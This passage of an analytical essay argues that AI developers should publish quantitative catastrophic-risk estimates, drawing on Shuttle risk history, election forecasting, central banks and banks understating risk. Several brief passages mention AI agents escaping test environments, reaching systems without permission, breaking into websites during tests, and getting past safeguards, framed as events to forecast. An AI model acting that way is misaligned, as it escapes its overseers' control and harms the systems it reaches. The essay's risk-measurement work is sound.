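Correlation can also be negative, which narrows the range. The feedback Roger described could make the correlation negative, because competition for easy victims would lower the chance of success, or positive, because a higher chance of success would attract more attackers. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model the second effect. A developer that treats its factors as independent should at least also publish the result for a moderate positive correlation.

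Even if the developer learned one of the five independent factors exactly, the range would shrink only from twelvefold to ninefold. Similarly, Murray and colleagues found that all four main factors contributed about equally to the uncertainty in their nine scenarios. But when one input is much less certain than the rest, research on that input is far more useful, and a published calculation lets outsiders identify it.

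### The chance that the calculation itself is wrong

Wide ranges on the inputs still assume that the developer multiplied the right things together. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a calculated probability applies only if the argument behind it is sound. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the event that the argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

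Suppose a developer calculates a risk of one in a million. A reader thinks there is a 0.1% chance that the argument has a serious flaw, and that the risk would be 1% if it did. The case where the argument is sound adds just under one in a million to the reader's estimate, and the case where it is flawed adds ten in a million. The reader should therefore believe the risk is about 11 in a million, nearly all of it from the possibility of a mistake.

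Assuming a 0.1% chance of a serious flaw favors the developer. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the top ones, and papers can contain serious errors without being retracted. Hospital studies implied that staff got the dose wrong in 1% to 2% of cases, although lives depended on it. Audits found errors in around 88% of working spreadsheets. Many such errors are harmless, but these figures make it hard to believe that a new kind of risk calculation is 99.9% reliable.

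According to the paper, an argument can fail in three ways. The background theory may be inadequate, the risk model built from it may leave out something important, or someone may have made a mistake in the calculation. For AI, the theory might include the assumption that test scores predict how much an AI system helps real attackers. A reader might put the chance that the theory is adequate at 90%, the chance that the risk model is adequate, given the theory, at 90%, and the chance that the arithmetic is right at 99%. The chance that all three hold is then about 80%, which leaves a one in five chance of a flaw. If the risk given a flaw is still 1%, the total risk is about 1 in 500, and the calculated one in a million has almost no effect on it.

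Ord and colleagues agree that, in general, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. But when the calculated risk is extremely small, the true risk can be much higher but only slightly lower, so the correction matters most for reassuring results. For example, Anthropic's estimates for novel weapons run from 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade. With the same one in five chance of a flaw and 1% risk if there is one, the low estimate would rise about fortyfold, to around 1 in 500, while the high estimate would hardly change.

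Outside review can reduce some of this uncertainty. To test whether a reviewer would notice bad inputs, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities in a cyber scenario, along with the reasons given for them, and sent the set to an expert. The expert objected to all three. This is encouraging, but the test involved only one expert, and none of the planted errors was an omission.

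A second calculation helps more, provided it is independent. If two arguments each have a one in a thousand chance of being flawed, and the flaws are unrelated, the chance that both are flawed is one in a million. But two AI risk models may well draw on the same experts and benchmarks, which would make the gain smaller.

Engineers have tried to measure how much risk their calculations miss. In *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett used what NASA had learned from its accidents to estimate the true risk of earlier Space Shuttle flights. By their estimate, the true risk before the 25th flight, on which Challenger broke apart, was about five times what a detailed calculation at the time would have shown. They put the ratio at about ten for the early Soviet Molniya and Soyuz rockets, which were built in a great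 hurry. For the American Delta, which engineers developed from an existing rocket, known risks accounted for nearly all of the total risk.

They suggest setting aside a margin for risks the calculation missed. The margin is about four times the calculated risk for a complex new system built under significant time pressure, where cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety. It is up to nine times for a system built under extreme time pressure with technology well beyond the builders' experience. Neither description is obviously unfair to AI developers, though some would probably object to being placed in either group.

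In the invented cyber case, a margin of four times the calculated risk means that the calculated loss can be at most a fifth of the tolerance, or $20 million. The condition becomes 40 × (1.5*u* − 1) ≤ 20, and the highest acceptable *u* falls from 2.3 to exactly 1, so the developer couldn't release a model that made attackers any more successful. These ratios come mostly from rockets, and Benjamin and colleagues intend them for systems whose known risks have been fully assessed and checked against similar systems with long records. AI has no such systems to check against, so there is no good reason to think that a smaller margin would be enough.

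### The objection from false precision

These difficulties lead many people to conclude that developers shouldn't publish numbers at all. Readers will treat a number as a measurement even if it is mostly opinion.

The Frontier Model Forum makes this argument on practical grounds. AI developers have little history to draw on, their systems may fail in entirely new ways, and the results depend on how people and institutions respond, which is hard to model. Asking experts doesn't solve these problems. If three experts guess 1%, 3% and 10%, the average is 4.67%, but the last two digits are meaningless and the first is doubtful.

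Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, think there is a more basic problem than missing data. Assigning probabilities first requires a list of what could happen, and with AI that list may leave out some of the worst outcomes because nobody has imagined them. Drug regulators, by contrast, may not know how often a new medicine will damage the liver, but they know what liver damage is and how to recognise it.

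The size of the worst outcome is also a problem. Collman, Rogero and Brewer contrast AI with bridge building in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI. A bridge may collapse and kill people, but it won't kill a billion of them, so its builders know roughly the worst that can happen. They argue that AI developers have no such upper limit on harm, since some of them talk about human extinction.

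This can make an expected-harm calculation useless. Suppose someone adds to the cyber example a catastrophe that would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year's output of the world economy. If its yearly probability is 1 in 10 million, it adds $10 million a year to expected harm, which is tolerable, but if the probability is 1 in 100,000, it adds $1 billion, ten times the developer's limit. No known method can distinguish between those probabilities, so even careful estimates of attempts and success rates may not affect the answer.

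The Space Shuttle is the standard example of a bad risk estimate. The physicist Richard Feynman, who took part in the official investigation of the 1986 Challenger accident, reported in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle* that working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. Feynman noted that, at the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one. NASA eventually lost two in 135 flights, or about 1 in 68.

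But the history is a better argument against unexplained numbers than against calculation. NASA had data that contradicted the managers. A safety officer had counted 121 failures in nearly 2,900 earlier launches of solid-fuel rockets, about 1 in 25, and Feynman thought 1 in 50 was reasonable for mature designs. NASA officials answered that the shuttle carried people, so its chance of success was "necessarily very close to 1.0". They said that crewed programmes used engineering judgement, while uncrewed ones used numerical probability. Feynman asked why, if judgement was the better guide, the managers' judgement differed so much from the engineers'.

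The estimates collected by Benjamin and colleagues support the same conclusion. A 1982 estimate based on engineering judgement put the chance of loss between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. A year later, an analyst who made more use of data got about 1 in 35. NASA's first in-house probabilistic risk assessment, in 1995, gave 1 in 131, and an unpublished one in 1998 gave 1 in 234. Those made after the loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 gave between 1 in 61 and 1 in 90. All of these estimates from 1983 onward are within a factor of four of the actual record, whereas the managers' figure was wrong by a factor of about 1,500.

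This comparison makes the calculations look a little more accurate than they were. Two accidents are a small sample, and the risk changed as NASA altered the design. A later reconstruction put the risk of the first flight at about 1 in 12, so even the estimate of 1 in 35 was too optimistic when it was made. Rocket engineers also had thousands of launches to learn from. Still, NASA's managers would have had great difficulty publishing any working behind their figure of 1 in 100,000.

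### Words are imprecise too

A developer that withholds its numbers still has to describe the risk, usually in words. Intelligence agencies have long experience with the results. Sherman Kent, a historian who helped run the US Central Intelligence Agency's estimates office, describes the best-known case in *Words of Estimative Probability*. In 1951 the office reported that a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia that year was a "serious possibility". A few days later, the head of the State Department's policy planning staff asked Kent what odds the phrase meant.

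Kent had meant about 65%. When he asked the board members who had produced the estimate, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%, according to an account by Andrew and Michael Mauboussin that Collins (2018) quotes in *How likely is “likely”?*. They had agreed on the wording without agreeing on the probability. An 80% chance of invasion calls for very different preparations than a 20% chance.

In *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, which reports a survey for the same agency, Wark found general agreement about the meaning of "probable" and a few similar terms, but much disagreement about other expressions. A developer could therefore improve a verbal rating by defining it. If Anthropic said that "very low" meant less than 1 in 10,000 per year, for instance, readers could at least hold the company to that, but the company would then be publishing a number as well as a verbal rating.

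Vague wording also makes bad models harder to correct. Murray and colleagues observe that it is very hard to disprove a prediction that AI will "significantly" increase harm. If a risk model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and consistent yearly records show no increase, the modellers know that something in the model is wrong and that they have to look for it.

*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) adds that rough and disputed probabilities are normal in risk management, and that people have to rely on them when they must make a choice and doing nothing is one of the options. A developer deciding whether to release a model faces such a choice.

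Collman and colleagues likewise want developers to publish numbers, even though they believe the risks are unbounded and poorly understood. They say sound practice requires putting a number on one's uncertainty, "even if that number is itself a guess". A developer that understands little should give a very uncertain estimate. Collman and colleagues answer the complaint that critics would attack the numbers by saying that exposing them to such criticism is largely the point of publishing them.

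I find—

a careful analyst might write—that the risk is about 1% a year, but it could be anywhere from 0.01% to 10%. Such a statement solves Kent's problem, because readers know what the analyst believes. It doesn't show that the belief is well founded, and this part of the objection survives. Members of the public may also misread a probability, however carefully the developer states it.

Published models would also still omit outcomes that nobody has imagined. Carpenter and colleagues suggest having one team write detailed stories of possible catastrophes while insurance underwriters separately estimate the likelihood and cost of each. This would lengthen the list of known dangers, but they accept that the list would remain incomplete. Published totals would therefore still be lower bounds.

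### What a release should contain

Collman and colleagues ask developers for five things: the total risk they expect to cause, how reliable their safeguards are, how often their tests miss dangers or raise false alarms, how much residual risk they will accept, and how they arrived at each number. A reader who wants to rework a threshold and its ranges needs somewhat more detail:

1. The harm that the estimate covers, the period, and the baseline with its date. The developer should also say whether the figure is for one model, all its models or the whole industry.
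2. Each input's best estimate and range, with its source. For expert judgements, this includes the individual answers and whether any came from a language model.
3. The formula and code, including how the inputs depend on each other.
4. The result as a distribution, with the median, the mean and the chance of exceeding the tolerance. Murray and colleagues note that decision-makers may prefer the chance of exceeding a given loss to an average.
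5. The threshold recalculated under less favourable assumptions, especially about safeguards.
6. The dangers left out, and the allowance made for them and for mistakes in the model.
7. The tolerance, the statistic that the developer compares with it, and the evidence that would make it revise the estimate.

NASA received similar advice about the shuttle. A proposal published by the National Academies recommended expressing the chance of losing the vehicle as a curve, whose width would show how uncertain the estimate was, and presenting the evidence behind it.

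Readers can spot some signs of a poor release without calculating anything. The release may give a single figure with no range, or a final range narrower than that of one of its main inputs, which could happen only if errors in the inputs offset each other. It may use a refusal rate in testing as the estimate of a safeguard's effectiveness. It may also compare the risk with car crashes or meteorites without stating a risk tolerance.

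A year without serious incidents does not show that a developer's safeguards improved during that year. Hamlin (2011) found in *Shuttle Risk Progression* that the space shuttle's risk hardly fell over its first 25 flights because nobody had dealt with the main causes. It fell substantially only after accidents had exposed those causes.

Near misses are even worse evidence of safety. Before the Challenger accident, hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets to a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test. Officials called this a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the seals were not supposed to erode at all, so the damage showed that something was wrong and that nobody understood it. If an AI model gets past one safeguard and a second one stops it, the developer should explain why the first safeguard failed and raise its estimate of how often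 that safeguard fails.

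## Showing forecasts to the public: election models and central banks

Many readers would look only at the headline number, even if a release included all of this. Election forecasters have published probabilities to a mass audience since 2008, so there is good evidence about how people read such a number and how long it takes to find out whether it was accurate. Central banks are a closer parallel to AI developers, because they publish forecasts of an economy they are also trying to steer.

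### How one assumption separated the 2016 forecasts

Sites such as FiveThirtyEight feed polls, and usually some economic data, into a model that simulates an election thousands of times. A candidate's published chance of winning is the share of simulations they win. The sites generally also publish forecasts for each state and a description of their method. The Economist also published the code for its 2020 model.

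FiveThirtyEight kept the code for its election model private but released the simulated results, which were enough for the statistician Andrew Gelman to find a fault. In the simulations, Donald Trump tended to do worse in Washington when he did better in Mississippi, and some other pairs of very different states showed the same pattern. A developer that can't publish its code could still publish its simulated results, which would let outsiders look for similar faults.

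Just before the 2016 presidential election, FiveThirtyEight gave Hillary Clinton a 71% chance of winning, the New York Times 85%, HuffPost 98% and the Princeton Election Consortium about 99%, according to iMediaEthics. All four used much the same polls. *Projecting Confidence* (Westwood, Messing and Lelkes, 2020) traces the figures above 90% to forecasters who allowed too little for polling error, including errors shared across polls. If Trump's supporters are less willing to answer pollsters in Wisconsin, they are probably less willing in Michigan too, and the polls in both states will be wrong in the same direction.

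A simplified example shows how much this matters. Suppose ten equally important states decide an election, polls put a candidate at 52% in each, and the typical polling error in one state (one standard deviation) is 3 percentage points. Suppose also that she wins if her average share across the ten is above 50%. If *ρ* is the correlation between the errors in any two states, the typical error in her average share is

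3 × √((1 − *ρ*)/10 + *ρ*)

| Correlation between states | Typical error in the average | Her chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.9 points | 98% |
| 0.1 | 1.3 points | 94% |
| 0.4 | 2.0 points | 84% |
| 1 | 3.0 points | 75% |

Every row uses the same polls, yet the forecasts cover most of the 2016 range. In the cyberattack example, correlation widened the range without changing the central estimate. Here it changes the headline figure, because that figure is the chance of crossing a threshold. A developer that publishes its chance of exceeding a risk tolerance should therefore publish its correlation assumptions alongside it.

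The forecaster responsible for the 98% figure later wrote for the Center for Politics that marketing such forecasts to the general public was "at best a disservice".

### What people make of a win probability

Westwood and his co-authors tested how people read these forecasts. They described an invented Senate race to 4,151 Americans and gave them a candidate's expected share of the vote, her chance of winning, or both. The two numbers came from the same simulated polls, so a 55% share of the vote corresponded to an 87% chance of winning. The average answers were:

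| What people saw | Vote share they expected | Chance of winning they reported |
|---|---|---|
| 55% of the vote | 56.5% | 59.6% |
| 87% chance of winning | 64.6% | 69.9% |

People who saw the probability expected a landslide, but they put the chance of winning well below the 87% they had read. About 9% of those who saw only the probability confused the two quantities and gave roughly that number as the vote share. Adding a margin of error to the vote share did not change anyone's answers.

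In a second experiment, 1,171 people played a game for money. In each round they could pay $1 to vote for their team, and they gained $2 if it won and lost $2 if it didn't. The forecasts they saw were random. When the stated chance of winning was 20 points away from even, voting fell by 3.4 percentage points, and at 40 points it fell by 6.9. Forecasts of vote share had no detectable effect. People who scored well on a numeracy test reacted much like everyone else.

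Nate Silver, who founded FiveThirtyEight, replied that the experiments showed people to be underconfident. Gelman (2020), in *So what about that claim that probabilistic election forecasts depress voter turnout*, saw no evidence for this, but the second row of the table supports Silver on the chance of winning and Westwood and colleagues on the margin of victory. The two findings are compatible, since people can give a candidate a lower chance of winning than the forecast does and still expect a landslide.

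Oleg Urminsky, who ran similar experiments with Lucy Shen, raised a more damaging objection about turnout. Across four studies with 854 people, they found no significant effect on whether people intended to vote. The other side answered that 93% of people in their own survey said they would vote, which leaves almost no room to detect an effect, whereas voting in the game cost money. Gelman concluded that people do misread the forecasts, but said he didn't know whether this could swing an election. His uncertainty seems right, because a $1 game is very different from a real election.

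The experiments used probabilities from about 1% to 90%, most of them far larger than a yearly risk of catastrophe, so they are weak evidence about how people would read a risk of 0.1%. They suggest that a margin of error won't correct a misleading headline, and that a developer should keep the size of a harm separate from its probability. Giving people both numbers reduced outright confusion from about 9% to 2%, but their estimates of the chance of winning were less accurate than when they saw only the probability. Other formats have not solved the problem either. *Is there a middle ground in communicating uncertainty in election forecasts* (2020) suggests that displays of individual simulated outcomes may have helped some readers a little without changing much.

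Officials can make the same mistake as voters. Westwood and his co-authors cite reports that confidence in a Clinton victory contributed to the Obama administration's muted response to Russian interference in the election. A government that reads that there is a 95% chance of no AI-assisted attack might likewise prepare too little for one.

### How long it takes to score a forecaster

The usual measure of a probability forecast is the Brier score, the squared gap between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and lower scores are better. When Clinton lost, the 71% forecast scored 0.50 and the 99% forecast scored 0.98, while a 50% forecast would have scored 0.25. But a good forecaster who says 71% should still be wrong 29% of the time, so one score means little. Scorers average over many forecasts and also check calibration, which is whether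 events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Grimmer, Knox and Westwood (2024) calculated how many elections it takes to judge a forecaster's skill in *Assessing the Reliability of Probabilistic US Presidential Election Forecasts May Take Decades*. FiveThirtyEight had picked three of the last four winners. A forecaster who is right that often would need 24 elections, or 96 years, to have a 95% chance of a better record than someone guessing at random. Telling two good forecasters apart takes far longer. If the favourite truly has an 89% chance in every election, a forecaster who always says 89% would need 2,588 years to be reliably ahead of one who always says 85%.

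Each election also produces results from 50 states, which looks like a lot more evidence. But a forecaster who is wrong about one state is often wrong about similar ones. The formula that Grimmer and colleagues use implies that *N* equally correlated results are worth only

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent ones. With 50 states and a correlation of 0.3, that is about three. Even with state results, and on the generous assumption that elections never change, they found that a perfect forecast would need 21 elections to separate itself from The Economist's.

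Evidence against a bold forecast can build up much faster. Clinton's defeat was 29 times as likely under the 71% forecast as under the 99% one, so a single election was strong evidence against the 99% forecast. Had she won, the result would have favoured that forecast by only 1.4 to 1. A developer that puts the risk of catastrophe very low is in the same position. Years without a catastrophe barely support its estimate, and it would take a catastrophe to provide strong evidence against it.

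Statisticians use the rule of three to put an upper limit on the risk of an event that hasn't yet been observed. If an event has probability *p* each year, the chance of *n* years without it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives a *p* of about 3/*n*, so *n* years without the event can rule out only annual risks above 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. Supporting a claim that a developer's risk is below 1% a year therefore takes about 300 event-free developer-years. The twelve companies with safety policies in METR's count would together need about 25 years to support that claim, and about 2,500 years to support a claim that the risk is below one in 10,000 a year.

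This assumes that the companies' risks are equal, constant and independent. But the companies replace their models every few months, which can change the risk, and if all the models shared a flaw, twelve companies' years without an incident would provide little more evidence than one company's.

Scoring therefore has to use events that happen more often. A developer could publish dated forecasts of questions such as these:

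- Will outside testers find a jailbreak that works on most forbidden requests within a month of release?
- How many times in the next quarter will an AI agent get out of a test environment or reach a system it has no permission to use?
- How much traffic will turn out to have bypassed the safeguards?
- How many cases of serious misuse will the company confirm, and how long will each have gone unnoticed?
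- What uplift will the next controlled trial find?

Monthly forecasts on five such questions would produce 60 results a year, although the results would be correlated. For example, if Anthropic had forecast a very low chance that its models would break into real websites during tests, the three incidents it found in 2026 would have been strong evidence against the forecast.

Nuclear regulators score near misses in a related way. Since 1979, an NRC programme has examined incidents at US reactors and calculated how likely core damage was, given what had already gone wrong. An incident counts as a precursor if that chance was at least one in a million. After one safeguard fails, an AI developer could similarly estimate how likely the others were to fail too. These methods don't test the last step from failed safeguards to catastrophe, but they would show whether the estimators are right about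 as often as they expect to be.

One can also check a forecast without knowing the outcome. A forecaster who uses all the available information should not be able to predict the direction of the next revision. *Grappling with uncertainty in forecasting the 2024 U.S. presidential election* (2024) points out that swings from 90% to 10% should therefore be very unlikely. A sound forecast at 90% has at most a one in nine chance of ever falling to 10%.

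To use this check, a developer would have to keep forecasting the same event, such as an AI-assisted attack that kills a thousand people before 2030. A sound forecast of such a rare event should mostly fall gradually as time passes without an attack, with occasional jumps upward. If the forecast rises a little at every revision, the first estimate was probably too low.

### Forecasts by someone who controls the outcome

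Election forecasters have little or no effect on the result they predict, whereas a central bank tries to influence the inflation it forecasts. If the Bank of England expects too much inflation, it can raise interest rates, and its forecast may then prove wrong because it acted. AI developers are in much the same position. If a developer estimates a high risk, it can add safeguards or hold back the model, and nobody will then find out whether the estimate was right.

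Central banks deal with this by publishing conditional forecasts, which are predictions that apply only if certain assumptions hold. After inflation rose far above the Bank of England's forecasts, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve examined the Bank's use of conditional forecasts. *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England* (Bernanke, 2024) explains that the Bank's main forecast assumes that interest rates will follow the path implied by financial markets and that the government will carry out its announced policies, and that it bases energy prices on futures markets.

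When such a forecast fails, analysts can rerun the same model with the true input values and see how much of the error remains. *Central reservations* (Taylor, 2026), a speech by a member of the committee that sets the Bank's interest rate, reports that, by this test, much of the error in forecasting inflation for late 2022 came from energy prices after Russia's invasion of Ukraine and from other global factors.

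A developer could publish its risk estimate in the same form. It might state how much harm it expects if its classifiers cover all traffic, nobody steals the model, and no rival releases a stronger one before next summer. Readers could then distinguish a false assumption from a bad risk model.

The public tends to overlook the conditions a forecast depends on. In August 2022 the Bank of England forecast high inflation and a long recession. It had assumed that the government would do nothing about household energy bills, although people generally expected the government to act. Bernanke warns that such episodes can reduce confidence in the Bank. The Bank's rules largely dictated that assumption. An AI developer chooses its own assumptions, so it has less excuse for publishing an estimate based on ones it doesn't believe.

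Assumptions can also move a forecast towards its target. Taylor argues that market interest rates have recently been higher than the rates people really expected. Rates that high should have pushed inflation below the 2% target, so forecasts that ended near 2% implicitly relied on future boosts to demand. Those boosts never came, and the Bank repeatedly had to revise inflation down and unemployment up. Readers should ask what forecasters assumed when inflation repeatedly returns to 2% in their forecasts, and what AI developers assumed when their estimates of residual risk are always just below the limit.

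### The fan chart and what replaced it

For many years the Bank showed its uncertainty with fan charts, in which shaded bands around the most likely path widen further into the future. The Bank based the width on its forecast errors since 2004, giving less weight to 2020. The committee could widen or narrow the fan, which it rarely did, or tilt it to show that the risks were mostly on one side. The full width was supposed to contain the outcome 90% of the time.

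Bernanke recommended dropping the charts because he thought they had weak conceptual foundations, added little information and received little attention from the public. He suggested instead publishing the record of past errors, along with scenarios showing what would happen if particular assumptions were wrong. Economists had mixed feelings about losing the charts, according to King's College London's *A new e-book collects leading economists' reactions to the Bernanke Review*. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Risks in the UK* (Aikman, Bidder and colleagues, 2025) found that the fan charts for inflation had been fairly well calibrated, and those for economic growth less so. Taylor also defends the charts, arguing that removing them doesn't remove the uncertainty and that a forecast drawn as a single line can look too precise.

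An AI developer couldn't build a fan chart this way for catastrophic risk, because it has no record of past forecast errors. Its range would rest entirely on judgement. It could build one from past errors for precursor events after a few years of scoring its forecasts of them.

The Bank of England (2024) promised to act on all twelve of Bernanke's recommendations. In January 2026 it began a series of public evaluations with its *Forecast Evaluation Report* (2026), which tests whether past forecasts were accurate and unbiased. The Bank also released a technical paper on the methods so that outside experts could comment on them. It publishes spreadsheets of its projections and of the data behind most of its charts, as it did with its July *Monetary Policy Report* (2026).

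In April, when conflict in the Middle East had made energy prices very uncertain, the Bank of England's *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) set out three scenarios instead of a central forecast. Taylor argued in June that scenarios can't replace a central forecast, because each one departs from a central case that readers need to know. He also warned that people may assume the middle scenario is the most likely. He then showed the missing baseline himself, and explained that the Bank had set energy prices in the worst scenario at roughly the 95th percentile implied by options markets.

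By November the Bank of England had a central projection again. Its latest *Monetary Policy Report* (2026) presents the central projection alongside two scenarios, one with higher energy prices and one with weaker demand, and shows how interest rates might need to respond in each.

Scenarios suit AI risk because they are easy to understand and don't depend on one uncertain total. But a developer that publishes only scenarios can describe an alarming case and a mild one without committing to a probability for either.

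### Interest-rate paths, open models and late release

Some central banks also forecast their own decisions. Sweden's Riksbank publishes an expected path for its interest rate, and the Federal Reserve publishes a chart with a dot for each policymaker's view of where rates should go. Bernanke thought a published path would make the Bank of England's policy clearer but could give strong guidance when the committee would rather give none. He left open whether the Bank should publish one, which some economists in the King's College collection regretted. Taylor favours a path based on staff models, because market rates have predicted the Bank's actual rate very poorly.

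The equivalent for an AI developer is a forecast of which safeguards it expects to have at each level of capability and what it would do if its risk estimate doubled. Outsiders could then anticipate its response to bad news and would notice if it changed its mind. The Federal Reserve's dots are also a tested way to publish the kind of internal disagreement that Anthropic's one-word misalignment rating concealed.

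The Federal Reserve also publishes a major forecasting tool, FRB/US, its large model of the American economy. Anyone can download the equations and code and run policy experiments. But Bernanke stresses that no central bank relies entirely on models, and that human judgement is sometimes the dominant part. The Federal Reserve's staff forecasts, which include those judgements, remain confidential for about five years. Outsiders can therefore test how the model economy responds to higher interest rates, but can't see what the staff currently expect. They would be in a similar position if an AI developer released its risk model's code without the expert estimates in it.

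Releasing forecasts late is still useful. Staff can give policymakers an unwelcome forecast without moving markets, and they know outsiders will eventually check its accuracy. In a 2000 paper, the economists Christina and David Romer used the released forecasts and found that the Federal Reserve's staff had predicted inflation better than commercial forecasters.

Five years would be far too long for AI, because few people would still be using the models by then. A developer could instead wait a year, or until it retires the model, to release details such as individual experts' answers, which people need mainly for scoring the forecasts. It would need to publish the risk estimate and the tolerance earlier, because people who want to object to a risk need to know about it before they are exposed to it.

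### When everyone follows the same number

On the night of the 2018 congressional elections, FiveThirtyEight's live forecast briefly gave the Republicans a 60% chance of winning the House of Representatives because its estimates from partial counts were biased. According to Westwood and his co-authors, the odds of a Republican win on a betting market then rose above 50%, and US government bond yields briefly rose by 0.02 to 0.04 percentage points. Traders could have examined the counts themselves, but many seem to have followed the forecast.

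In 2002 the economists Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin showed how a public forecast can leave people worse off even if everyone is rational. In their model, each person wants to be right about the state of the world but also to act as others do. Each has private information, and everyone sees the same public forecast. Because the forecast helps people predict both the truth and what others will do, they rely on it more than its accuracy justifies.

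Let *α* be the precision of the public forecast (one divided by the variance of its error), *β* the precision of each person's private information, and *r* the strength of the wish to match others, from 0 to 1. The weight that people put on the public forecast is

*α* / (*α* + (1 − *r*)*β*)

Suppose *r* is 0.8 and the public forecast is a quarter as precise as people's private information. If they cared only about accuracy, they would give the forecast a weight of 20%, but they give it 56%. Their average squared error is 43% larger than if nobody had published a forecast, because they give too little weight to their more precise private information.

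Lars Svensson, another economist, replied in 2006 that the model supports openness in most realistic cases. Making a public forecast slightly more accurate can do harm only if *r* is above one half and the forecast is less than an eighth as precise as private information. Publishing a forecast is also better than publishing none whenever *α*/*β* is greater than 2*r* − 1, which is always true if the forecast is at least as precise as private information. In the example, a forecast of equal precision would reduce the average squared error by 28%.

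Central banks probably meet that condition, since they have large staffs and good data. *Forecasting for monetary policy* (2025) found that the Bank of England's inflation forecasts remained accurate relative to common benchmarks even after its recent large errors.

AI developers have strong reasons to match each other, since a developer may lose customers if it is much stricter than its rivals and will get the blame after an accident if it is much laxer. If a respected company published a yearly risk of 0.1%, others might settle on a similar figure and explain away their own tests when these suggested a higher risk.

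Whether this would do harm depends on how good the published number is compared with what each developer already knows. Some inputs, such as the number of criminal groups or the cost of a typical attack, are the same for every developer. For these, a published estimate that draws on many experts is probably better than one company's guess, so publishing it should help even if everyone copies it. But a company's own tests are likely to be much more informative about its models than a rival's risk estimate, which describes different models with different safeguards. Copying a rival's estimate would be worse than copying in Morris and Shin's model, where everyone is trying to estimate the same thing.

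Withholding estimates wouldn't prevent this kind of anchoring. Taylor warns that if a central bank gives no central view, markets and commentators may supply their own, and AI developers could just as easily settle on a commentator's guess. Developers would do better to submit their estimates to a regulator or auditor before seeing anyone else's, and then all publish them at the same time. SaferAI's expert panel worked in much this way on a small scale. Developers should also publish the inputs behind their totals, so that a rival who wants to borrow a total has to consider which parts of it apply to its own models.

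## Gaming the estimate, the threshold and the test

If developers published at the same time, they couldn't copy each other's estimates, but each could still skew its own. A developer could also train its models to do well on a known test, or redefine a threshold that it is about to cross. Publication can make some of this gaming easier and some harder.

### Banks that estimated their own risk

The best evidence on self-serving risk estimates comes from banking. Under international rules known as Basel II, regulators let large banks use their own risk models to calculate how much capital (shareholders' money that can absorb losses) they needed. A bank that estimated less risk could hold less capital and earn a higher return on it.

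*The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) compared individual loans in Germany, where banks switched in stages from older, fixed rules to their own models. Banks systematically underreported risk, and those with more to gain did so more. In a working paper, Behn and colleagues found that the banks' estimates of default rates were 0.5 to 1 percentage points too low. If a bank expected 1% of a group of loans to default, the true figure would be 1.5% to 2%.

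Another version of the working paper, *The limits of model-based regulation*, reports that banks charged higher interest on loans made under their own models. Those loans defaulted more often and lost more money, although the models rated them as needing much less capital. The interest rates suggest that the banks knew about the extra risk, so the low estimates might not have been honest mistakes.

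Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, compared different banks' risk estimates for loans the banks had made jointly. Because the banks were estimating the risk of the same loan, differences between borrowers can't explain differences between the estimates. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, even when the researchers allowed for fixed differences between banks, such as one bank always being more optimistic than another.

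Banks also estimate the risk of their trading, usually as value at risk (VaR). A bank's one-day VaR at the 99% level is the loss it expects to exceed on only one trading day in a hundred. Outsiders can check this by counting the days on which the bank loses more. *The Strategic Underreporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) found that banks had substantially more of these violations in the quarter after their capital fell. The paper's first draft (2014) reported three times as many violations after a fall of one standard deviation. Regulators' penalties jump at a point where the gain from underreporting also changes, and the researchers used this jump to check that the wish to save capital was a cause of the underreporting.

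Banks underreported risk most often when the whole financial system was in danger. Their own measures are therefore least informative when accurate ones matter most, according to the World Economic Forum's *Is bank risk under-reported?* (2015).

JPMorgan's "London Whale" trades, which eventually lost more than $6 billion, show how a single change of model can lower reported risk. In January 2012, a trading unit at the bank exceeded its value-at-risk (VaR) limit while its bets on corporate credit were losing money. At the end of the month, the bank adopted a new model that cut the unit's reported VaR from $132 million to $66 million. The bank's own inquiry later found that the model relied on spreadsheets that staff updated by hand, and that one formula divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average.

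In April, JPMorgan published the result of this calculation, an average VaR of $67 million for the unit in the first quarter, without mentioning that it had changed the model. In May it went back to the old model and corrected the figure to $129 million. Investors had no way to know in April that the new model had cut the estimate by about half. If the bank had been required to publish the figures from both models whenever it made a change, investors could have asked about the difference then.

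Publishing only the estimate may make shading worse. Begley and colleagues argue in a draft paper that banks underreported risk partly to look safe to other market participants, and a published number gives a company more people to reassure. Publishing the inputs and method as well makes shading easier to detect, but a developer can still use subtler changes than JPMorgan's. If it lowers each of five inputs by 20%, which is well within any reasonable range of uncertainty, their product falls by about two-thirds (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33). Each input could be defensible on its own even though the resulting estimate is badly biased, so readers would need to check whether the developer's choices all lean the same way.

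The German evidence also weakens the case for relying on private review. Supervisors had to approve a bank's models before the bank could use them to set its capital, and the banks underreported anyway.

AI developers have no capital requirement to reduce, and nobody has shown that they understate their risk estimates as the banks did. But they gain from releasing models earlier, and they would be much harder to catch because an estimate of catastrophic risk can't be checked against daily results. If a bank halved its 99% VaR and its daily results followed a bell curve, it could expect about 30 violations a year instead of two or three. Smaller understatements can go unnoticed even with daily results. A bank with twice as many violations as it should have still has about a 44% chance of staying below five in a year, the number at which regulators' penalties begin.

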